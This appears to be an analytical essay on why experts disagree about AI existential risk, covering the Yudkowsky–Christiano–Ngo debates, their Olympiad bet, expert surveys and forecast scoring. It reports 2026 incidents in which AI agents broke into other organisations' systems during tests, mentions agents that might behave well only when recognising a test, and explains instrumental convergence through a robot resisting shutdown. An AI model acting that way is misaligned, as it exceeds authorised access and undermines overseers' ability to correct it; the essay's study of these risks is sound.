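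Alice has a good answer if the ten ways share a weakness. If there is an 80% chance that a single obstacle blocks them all, the 40% falls to 8%. Yudkowsky believes there is such an obstacle, namely that any AI strong enough to save the world is strong enough to destroy it, whichever plan people use. Arguing about the obstacle is then useful, and going through Bob's plans one at a time helps only if it shows that they keep failing for the same reason.

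They also talked past each other about governments. Yudkowsky's default, or mainline, prediction was that governments would not prepare for AGI, just as they had not prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007. He was not sure that this was more than 50% likely, but he thought it far likelier than any alternative described in equal detail, so a mainline prediction can be less likely than not. Ngo suggested that the Covid pandemic might teach a different lesson, that governments will restrict a new technology at colossal cost to avoid even a small risk. Yudkowsky took this as a forecast and called it absurdly optimistic. Ngo explained that it was one possibility among several, not his mainline prediction, and that he was only pointing out how Yudkowsky picked the pessimistic interpretation each time.

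Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them and had not even realised they were an option.

### Options that nobody can name yet

In a later conversation, Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss concrete ways for things to go right. Ngo was cautious because his model doesn't predict much about how different groups will respond to AI. He was more confident that people will have clearer options once they know more about how AI develops. For example, before modern machine learning, few people thought of limiting the computing power available for AI, because better algorithms seemed to matter more. Similarly, it would have been hard to describe successful nuclear arms control before anyone knew how to build a bomb, but people could make much better plans once they understood uranium enrichment.

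Yudkowsky replied that complicated things are not generally easier to control, even though each complication might offer a way to control them. For example, countries learned specific facts about biological weapons and wrote a specific treaty, but it failed. Shulman said that the treaty had no provisions for verification because the great powers did not care much about these weapons. The nuclear and chemical treaties did provide for verification, and it worked.

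Ngo suspected that if someone in the 1930s had told Yudkowsky how the next 80 years would go with nuclear weapons, he would have called the story "insanely optimistic" and expected people to be able to build bombs in their back yards within 30 years of the first one. Ngo admitted that he would not have had a compelling answer at the time. Yudkowsky said "maybe", and agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. But he pointed out that not every country can mine uranium and that centrifuges remained hard to build. Nuclear bombs also don't produce "streams of gold" that get richer until, at some unmarked point, the atmosphere catches fire, and he thinks AGI will be like that. He said he is more optimistic than the average person about most other dangers, including global warming.

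The nuclear example shows that people can fail to name a solution that is later found. But it is weak evidence that one will be found for AI, because Ngo chose the example knowing how it had turned out, and the case of biological weapons turned out differently.

Yudkowsky has a less charitable explanation for why optimists don't give details. In November 2021 he told Shah that optimism about AGI survives because people describe it abstractly. Someone who imagines an AI that "just helps humans" can picture it designing tiny factories when asked whether it is powerful, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. He said that once people describe a single system in full, they find that it can't be both powerful and safe. He asked how, concretely, a safe and narrow AI would help with alignment research.

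Shah replied that he had the same trouble with stories of doom. He could accept that a misaligned superintelligence would design a deadly pathogen, but he lacked a story for how people built it and why it was misaligned enough to cause extinction. According to the log of his conversation with Yudkowsky, he thought simple concrete stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones don't sound plausible, whether they end well or badly.

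Each then tried to supply what the other wanted. Shah suggested AI that links the activity inside a neural network to human concepts, so that people can see what the network is doing. Yudkowsky said he had many such ideas, but that better tools would only give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them. Shah also mentioned help with reviewing literature, and Yudkowsky answered that if this could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on it. For his own story, Yudkowsky told Shah to imagine MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games without being told their rules, made larger and trained on video games, text, images, puzzles and tasks for robots.

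He limited what he said because he did not want to suggest any method that might work and was not already obvious. He had described the same dilemma to Ngo. If a theory about how to build AGI is true, publishing it harms the world, and if it is false, an argument that relies on it is unsound. He may be right to keep quiet, but other people then can't check the part of his view that would yield the most specific predictions. Ngo, by contrast, was vague because he did not know.

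### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected before AGI

Christiano does make detailed forecasts, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff, so they seemed better placed to find a test. In their exchange, Christiano said that AI systems improve gradually on measures such as how long they take over a task or how good their output is. One measurable task is making further progress in AI without human input. He expects AI to speed up this research slightly before speeding it up radically, so people should be able to see a takeoff coming in the measurements. Yudkowsky thought that above some level of ability things go "whooosh", as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

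Ngo gave a general reason to side with Christiano. Humans can do whatever an AI system can't yet do, so its effect on the world should grow smoothly even if its abilities improve in jumps. He thought human culture had a sudden effect because no other intelligent species was there to do what we couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky replied that his own model included something like this, which was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output before AGI. Early systems would do one thing better than people, companies would build products around it, and their owners would take the profits and stop there.

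His other reason was regulation. We can already manufacture houses cheaply and design a vaccine in a day, he said, but laws and official procedures stop people from benefiting. Better AI would not remove those obstacles, so developers would make their money where few rules applied, for example by selling artificial companions. A superintelligence would not need anyone's permission, so he expected the economy to look fairly normal until shortly before the end. Ngo agreed that regulation is a huge problem but doubted it is severe enough to cause a fast takeoff.

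The two pictures look much the same until their last few years, when they differ enormously. Before then, in both, AI gets better, companies earn billions from it and most of the economy carries on. People who expect different futures can therefore agree about what they observe during that time and still disagree about what comes next.

Yudkowsky also claims less about this early period than Christiano does. Ngo asked him whether, between 2008 and 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. He could not think of much, and said that under his model he shouldn't expect to know such things except in "a rare flash of predictability". When Soares suggested that Yudkowsky seemed confident that humanity would not pass slowly through a stage of half-capable AI, Yudkowsky objected that his view allowed for this and that he would have no right to complain if it happened. Two months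 later he decided he had understated his confidence. He wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which people had systems that could dramatically increase world output and really used them for that. That prediction is much easier to test, though people would still have to agree on when the five years began.

### The search for a bet

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, and they spent a good deal of time on Discord looking for a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's future better than his own, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) explained that he did not expect such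 salaries to become common, and that he thought the $10 trillion training run would happen only after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. Yudkowsky was therefore partly wrong about what Christiano expected, and an event that Christiano doesn't expect can't test Christiano's view.

Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to settle when the bet should pay out. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win early only if the end of the world was so close that there was no time left for four years of growth, and Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay him just before it ended. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but found nothing that would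 be settled in time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a test in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which gives the world's best school mathematicians six problems over two days, each worth seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano had raised his estimate a good deal after looking up old problems and the scores needed for a medal. He gave only a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

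Christiano also worked out beforehand how far each result should move people. Evidence of one *bit* doubles the odds in favour of one side.

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Odds shift towards | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | Yudkowsky, by a factor of 2 | 1 bit |
| AI does not win gold | 84% | 92% | Christiano, by a factor of 1.1 | about 1/8 bit |

An observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would, after a gold medal, think Yudkowsky twice as likely as Christiano to be the better guide, a move from 50% to 67%. Without a gold medal, the observer would move to about 52% for Christiano. Both men thought no gold medal was much more likely, so the observer would probably learn very little from the bet. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, each such bet would give him only about a twentieth of a bit of evidence on average, and he would need more than a hundred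 independent bets to move the observer to 99% confidence in him.

### The Olympiad result

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, in the last contest that counted. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. It worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that an experimental language model had also reached the gold standard, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

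People had argued about the exact terms until shortly before the contest. In Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, some users thought a new model should count if it could solve the 2024 problems without having seen them. Others replied that it might have learned the answers in training. Christiano settled this by saying that developers had to build the system before the contest it entered. A commenter on his original post later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result in Yudkowsky's favour.

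Christiano's 4% prediction came out the other way, because neither company's system solved the hardest problem. It might easily have failed in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants managed. Under Christiano's rule, the sixth problem usually counted as the hardest, but the third counted instead if it was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and the sixth was in algebra. That was the case in 2024, and the systems failed on the third. They had also taken up to three days and needed experts to translate the problems, so they might not have qualified anyway.

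One commenter on the bet, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, warned in 2022 that winning gold and solving the hardest problem were very different tests. He pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 happened to suit computers, so a specialised program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the actual result. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then. The medals therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers had chosen.

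Yudkowsky won fairly, but both men had thought a gold medal would probably not happen. He had left more room for a surprise, which fits his view that the path to AGI is hard to predict. Christiano had said beforehand that losing would suggest his own error bars were too narrow. The ratio of 2 to 1 compares guesses that each man had spent a few hours on. A commenter objected that the result should move people by more like 5%, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

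He had also explained why the bet would be weak evidence about takeoff. Few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, so there was no trend to extrapolate and no crowded market that would make steady progress likely. Both men were also optimistic about similar methods. Even so, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. These changes are larger than his caution about the bet suggests, but they reflect what the medal would mean for AI rather than which of the two men to trust, which was the subject of the single bit.

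### Scoring the other statements from 2021

Ngo made one explicit forecast. He told Yudkowsky that his "advance prediction" was that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected math to need new techniques, but thought they would differ less from those used for Go than the Go techniques had differed from those used for chess. AI has clearly become good at mathematics, and has gone well beyond school contests since 2025, so the half of his prediction that said AI could do math has held up well.

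The word "shallowly" is harder to score. Luong and Lockhart say that their system explored many solutions at the same time and combined them before answering. Ngo could call this a large number of shallow thoughts. Yudkowsky could say that the shallow thoughts added up to something deep, since he had already considered a machine that thinks 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute and had asked whether shallow learning might add up in this way. The prediction also doesn't separate their views very well, because Yudkowsky told Ngo at once that he too had a sense that mathematics was shallower than science.

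He made three forecasts of his own about science, each less certain than the one before. He was pretty sure there would be no headline saying that GPT-4 was producing "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct". For a GPT-5 with the same architecture as GPT-3 but more layers and more training, his answer was "still largely 'nope'". He could not absolutely rule out that people would find some way to use shallow methods to produce such papers within five years, but he thought that expecting it would be like trying to name the next big surprise in advance.

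He was right about GPT-4. His second forecast concerns a system that may never have existed, since OpenAI trained the real GPT-5 to reason at length before answering and has not published its architecture. He attached no probability to the third. Testing it would also require someone to judge whether a paper is correct and whether the system that wrote it is shallow. Correct mathematics papers would not settle it, because both men expected mathematics to be easier than science.

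Yudkowsky also rejected peer review as a test. He recalled that three MIT students had once fooled academic venues with papers that a program had generated at random, and he didn't trust reviewers to recognise real science. Ngo found this reasonable but said it made it harder to find a test whose results they would predict differently. Ngo had already proposed another test, in which people of fairly low ability would study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison, because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He suggested instead giving the people a thousand arguments about inflation from Reddit and seeing whether they could write convincing ones of their own. They moved on without agreeing on a design.

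The statement that looks worst today is from September 2021, when Yudkowsky told Ngo: "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." Taken literally, it was arguably already wrong, because Waymo, owned by Google's parent, had been selling driverless rides to the public near Phoenix since 2020. By 2025 it was doing so in several large American cities. Yudkowsky probably meant much more widespread use, since he said in the same conversation that the people who build AGI could build a self-driving car if they wanted to, and that approval and deployment were the hard part. But he didn't say how many cars would count.

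In November he withdrew the wording as incautious, and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". This changes the score a lot. Suppose "expect" meant 60% and a rival had given the same event 5%. Since the event did not happen, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which is more than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad. If the tentative guess meant 20%, the factor is only 1.2. He never gave a figure, so nobody can say which is right. He made the correction years before the result was clear, so it was not an excuse after the fact.

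The same looseness can make a successful forecast count for very little. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for the most impressive technology that companies might sell before the end, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations. Such companions now exist, and he deserves some credit for choosing them when Ngo expected him to name something more advanced. But a person can say they would not be surprised by many things, and most of those things can fail to happen without counting against that person.

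Yudkowsky also said, "I expect GDP not to depart from previous trendlines before the world ends." IMF figures show that the world economy grew by between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2025, no faster than in the 2010s. So far he is right, and people who thought that AI as good as today's would already have transformed the economy are wrong. Christiano is not one of them, because he gave only a 25% chance to four years of very fast growth at any time before 2045. Ordinary growth in 2025 is therefore almost as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's forecast also doesn't specify how large a departure would have to be, or whether a boom in building data centres would count. A clear departure lasting several years would refute it, but it can't be finally confirmed unless the world ends.

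### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. These seem like the kind of events that people on each side would have made predictions about.

The closest thing to a test of rival forecasts in the 2021 logs is a remark by Soares. He guessed that Ngo expected "a couple of warning shots" and great new wealth before governments had to make their most important decisions about AI, and that Yudkowsky expected people to get realistic conversations with machines instead of warning shots. If the incidents count as warning shots, they favour Ngo's forecast, though people got the conversations too. But Soares was guessing at two other people's views, and he neither gave probabilities nor defined a warning shot. Ngo's hope also depended on what people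 would do after a warning shot. By default, Yudkowsky expected governments to do nothing until somebody had been killed.

In 2025, S.K. and Barnett and colleagues argued about whether people should expect to catch AI models plotting to kill everyone, but neither side said what it would conclude if an agent broke into a company's computers during a test.

Each camp can therefore fit the incidents into its own view. A pessimist can say that the agents found a way around an obstacle, as a consequentialist would, and that stronger agents will do so in ways that people can't stop. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can say that AI is failing while it is still weak enough for people to notice and study the failures, which makes a gradual takeoff safer. Someone who sees AI as normal technology can say that these were familiar security failures and that better isolation should prevent the next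 one. None of these readings is unreasonable, but people can construct all three after the event.

The disclosures did not bring Yudkowsky and Christiano closer to agreement. They were still far apart in August, after the first disclosure, when Yudkowsky debated Irving and Christiano wrote about his return to ARC. Both had long expected AI systems to misbehave, so the incidents could hardly have changed how far apart they were. Suppose Yudkowsky would have given such incidents a 90% chance by 2026 and Christiano 70%. The incidents would then shift the odds between their views by a factor of less than 1.3 in Yudkowsky's favour. Against a sceptic who had said 10%, the shift in his favour would be a factor of 9. Evidence of this kind can do more to test whether to worry about AI than to settle how much to worry.

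The companies' repairs offer another chance to test the forecasts, because both camps could predict now how often the next generation of agents will take unauthorised actions in tests like these. A lower rate would favour people who think developers can fix such problems as they appear. If a pessimist expects stronger agents to behave well only because they have learned to recognise a test, the pessimist would need to say so before the results come in, and name some evidence that would be different if the repairs had really worked.

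## Do the sceptics disagree because they do not know the arguments?

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics have never properly heard the case for worrying. This is plausible, because most AI researchers work on present systems and do not need to read about superintelligence for their work. *Domain ignorance* means not knowing the concepts or arguments that would change one's estimate of the risk. If domain ignorance explains most of the disagreement, good teaching should remove most of it.

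### What AI experts know about safety

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the people he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety. Field asked them how well they knew four ordinary machine-learning terms and four terms from AI safety.

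One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as surviving, whatever their main goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Pessimists use this idea to explain why an AI might resist people without hating them or having any instinct to survive.

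Most of the experts (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and a third knew no more than that about the alignment problem itself. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

These figures measure knowledge of terms, but people can know an idea by another name or work it out themselves. About half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a topic in machine-learning courses, so experts can be unfamiliar with a specialised term without being ignorant of the whole subject.

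Experts who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring that shows that about 5% of the variation in experts' opinions on this question goes along with their familiarity with the term. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but knowing how familiar an expert is with this term would hardly help predict their opinion of the risks.

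Field also found two clusters of belief: that AI is a controllable tool, and that it is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives. In the first cluster, experts who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that people overstate the risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. Experts who held the second view knew more of the safety terms. Many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. While 43% thought people overstate the risks, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

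### Which comes first, reading or worrying?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's survey as evidence that experts disagree partly because some have seen more of the safety arguments than others. The correlation in the survey fits this explanation, but it could also arise because worried people read more. Suppose that reading changes nobody's mind, and that half of a group of 100 researchers are already worried for other reasons. If 40% of the worried researchers and 20% of the others read the safety literature, 20 of the 30 readers will be worried, compared with 30 of the 70 non-readers. The correlation between reading and worrying is then 0.22, almost as large as the one Field found.

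Safety researchers probably account for some of the pattern, because they know the terms from their job and many may have chosen that job because they were worried. Another of Field's terms was *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers overwhelmingly rejected that statement. If all of them knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to roughly 25%, based on only about fifteen people.

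Sceptics can make the same accusation in return. The most worried experts knew slightly less about the ordinary machine-learning terms, so a sceptic could say they worry because they don't understand how real systems work. That correlation doesn't establish the cause either, since people who specialise in safety have less time to learn other things.

An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations, because the researcher decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Three were warnings, including Russell's summary of the case for concern and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change could easily have been due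 to chance.

This is weak evidence that arguments don't persuade experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also very different from years of study.

### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a longer exposure to the arguments in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after.

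The survey asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 51% to 57%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

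| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The simplest explanation for why people familiar with the arguments moved less is that they had already taken them into account. A Bayesian should not update on the same evidence twice. Kestin and Soares also suggest that experts could make better use of the counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so there may be no downward trend to explain.

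People who already know the arguments against their view are not always harder to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied people who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. Those who had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds no less than the others. The paper attributes this to the AI giving them detailed evidence that addressed their own reasons, whereas people usually hear generic objections. Conspiracy theories are a very different subject, but the people at Harvard who already knew the arguments may also have changed their views little because they heard the standard case again, rather than because their minds were closed.

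The most interesting result for the ignorance explanation is that, before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with people's estimates. But everyone had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so unworried people, both experts and newcomers, had probably stayed at home. After the talk, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more, so a sceptic could fairly say that the talk mostly persuaded those least able to judge it.

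The study has other weaknesses. Soares co-wrote it and was the speaker, and nobody ran a similar event with a sceptic. The survey asked about familiarity only afterwards, so people who had changed their minds may have decided they hadn't known much before. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

### Where the arguments separate

Another way to test the ignorance explanation is to find exactly where the two sides' arguments conflict. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include prominent optimists and pessimists about AI. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026.

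They used three language models. Two separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and broke it into conclusions and premises. The third compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then formed over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and asked whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a *root* if settling another clash would not make it disappear.

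For example, the models found seven disagreements between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The three root disagreements were about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance. Both men thought extinction would be unacceptable.

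| Type of premise | Share of root clashes over existential risk | Share expected from how often guests used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The causal disagreements were mainly about design and emergence. Optimists argued that people design AI, so it will lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists argued that abilities and goals can emerge in AI without anyone choosing them. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement about moral values. The revised figures are slightly less clear-cut, because about one root clash in nine concerned a value judgement.

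These results suggest that sceptics often know the pessimists' premises and reject them, but a person can also reject a claim because they misunderstand it. LeCun said on the podcast that social species have a built-in desire to dominate and that nobody has much reason to give AI the same desire. A pessimist would be wrong to reply that he had missed instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a desire, because he had publicly argued with Russell about it in 2019. He thought the argument was wrong, and had answered that designers would build safeguards into an AI's objectives.

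The podcast is a limited sample. One host chose the guests, and the guests were talking to a general audience, so they may have given the reasons they thought listeners would follow. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they checked the arguments against summaries the models had written, and did not check the later step of finding clashes.

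Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. For instance, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on the podcast that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses, a complaint he could make even if he knew them all.

### A difference of temperament

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who took part in some of the 2021 conversations, thinks mindset explains part of the difference. In a 2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-term effects, such as human extinction. Bensinger was puzzled that their field nevertheless seemed to carry on as if nothing were wrong.

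Bensinger thinks many researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. A toll bridge's financial planner is cautious if she assumes that few drivers will use it, while its engineer is cautious if he makes it strong enough for far more traffic than anyone expects. Researchers who predict that AGI will have modest effects are being cautious like the planner, but Bensinger wants them to act like the engineer.

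He also thinks researchers are waiting for an alarm that would make it respectable to worry, though there may never be one that everyone recognises. Third, he thinks they expect AGI to resemble the systems they know. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was harmless, but this is reassuring only if AGI resembles it in the ways that matter. Finally, he thinks people treat extinction as remote and abstract and don't picture the deaths of their own friends and families.

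None of these differences comes from not knowing an argument. But Bensinger himself expects catastrophe, and he was diagnosing mistakes in people who disagree with him without measuring how common those mistakes are. A sceptic could make a similar list for pessimists, which might include a taste for dramatic stories. Bensinger's account is also better at explaining why people who already put the risk at 10% don't act than why others put it near zero.

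One commenter replied that Bensinger had misdescribed the sceptics. According to the commenter, they are conservative about how far abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct evidence. They do not privately share Bensinger's picture of the world and then make timid choices. The commenter considered the philosopher David Thorstad quite conservative in this sense, and a laboratory scientist with no patience for philosophy even more so. Such a scientist may never treat extinction as a real possibility, and any probability they give in a survey won't represent a belief they act on.

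The commenter's view fits the earlier disputes well. Hanson and Ngo both knew the arguments, but Hanson wanted people to test abstractions on familiar cases first, and Ngo wanted advance predictions. The view also explains why more reading may not help, because someone who distrusts a type of argument has little reason to be persuaded by another example of it. This distrust may be more than a temperament, since people can give reasons for and against relying on abstract arguments.

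Neither Bensinger nor the commenter offered a test. Researchers could ask AI experts how much they trust abstract arguments in unrelated subjects, such as economics or cosmology, and see whether the answers predict their estimates of AI risk better than their familiarity with the arguments about AI risk does.

### Who chooses to study AI risk

The same commenter warned against treating safety researchers' opinions as showing what informed people conclude. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but this doesn't show that studying the arguments leads philosophers to believe, because believers are more likely to choose that speciality. In a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI topics, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems not doing what people intended would drastically reduce the value of the future. Many of them probably entered the field because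 they already thought something like this.

Selection can also make estimates too low. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose a career in AI may be those who see less danger in it. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so a survey of AI researchers will miss some of the most worried people.

Surveys are also subject to selection effects, because most people don't reply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, and the sample probably included too few staff from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

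Interviews with company staff are even more selective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Irving put it at about half. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

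### How much could ignorance explain?

Even if Field's correlation comes entirely from knowledge causing concern, ignorance of instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts think people overstate the risks. A few survey answers measure knowledge and beliefs crudely, which makes the correlation look smaller. If half the variation in each answer were random noise, the true correlation would be about −0.46, and the share would rise to 21%. But some of the correlation must also come from worried people reading more, which would lower the share again.

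The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a similar impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median probability of extinction from AI was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the risk and 5% among those who had thought little about it. In odds, the first figure is 1.9 times the second.

People who know the arguments well differ by much more than that. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, a factor of six in odds, and the full range was 5% to 95%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited, in part, people who shared their general outlook, so we might expect more agreement than usual in this group.

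Estimates also vary widely among researchers at the leading companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The two estimates have different conditions and time limits, but both men have access to the arguments.

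Ignorance might therefore explain between a twentieth and a fifth of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, though these are rough figures from small, selective samples. It can explain very little of the disagreement among people who have debated the subject for years. Koçak and colleagues note that even months of structured argument between opposing experts produced little convergence. Informed people can also change their minds for reasons other than learning a new argument. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who had known the arguments for more than a decade, as saying in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

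## How can justified confidence be told from overconfidence?

People who know the arguments about AI risk well still give estimates from near zero to near certainty, so at least some of them are probably overconfident. *Overconfidence* means holding probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's evidence or track record supports.

### Scoring a forecaster

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. Suppose Alice makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. She looks overconfident, because we would expect about nine if she were well calibrated. But ten forecasts are very few, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If only seventy out of a hundred came true, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

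Good calibration doesn't make someone a useful forecaster. If it rains on 30% of days and Bob gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, he is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* also rewards people for telling wet days from dry ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

N is the number of forecasts, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Each of Alice's seven successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of her three failures adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average is 0.25. She would have scored the same by saying 50% every time, and 0.21 by saying 70%.

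*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had an average score of 0.146, where lower is better, on the questions that had resolved from a 2019 tournament about AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the same score for superforecasters' combined forecasts in other tournaments, and 0.195 for regular forecasters' combined forecasts. The questions were different and easy questions produce low scores, so the matching figures don't show that the Metaculus users were as good as superforecasters.

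Neither measure can score a forecast of a catastrophe that has not happened, because both need a known outcome. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to calculate the scores. A single outcome would also be very weak evidence about calibration, since a well-calibrated person who says 90% is still wrong one time in ten.

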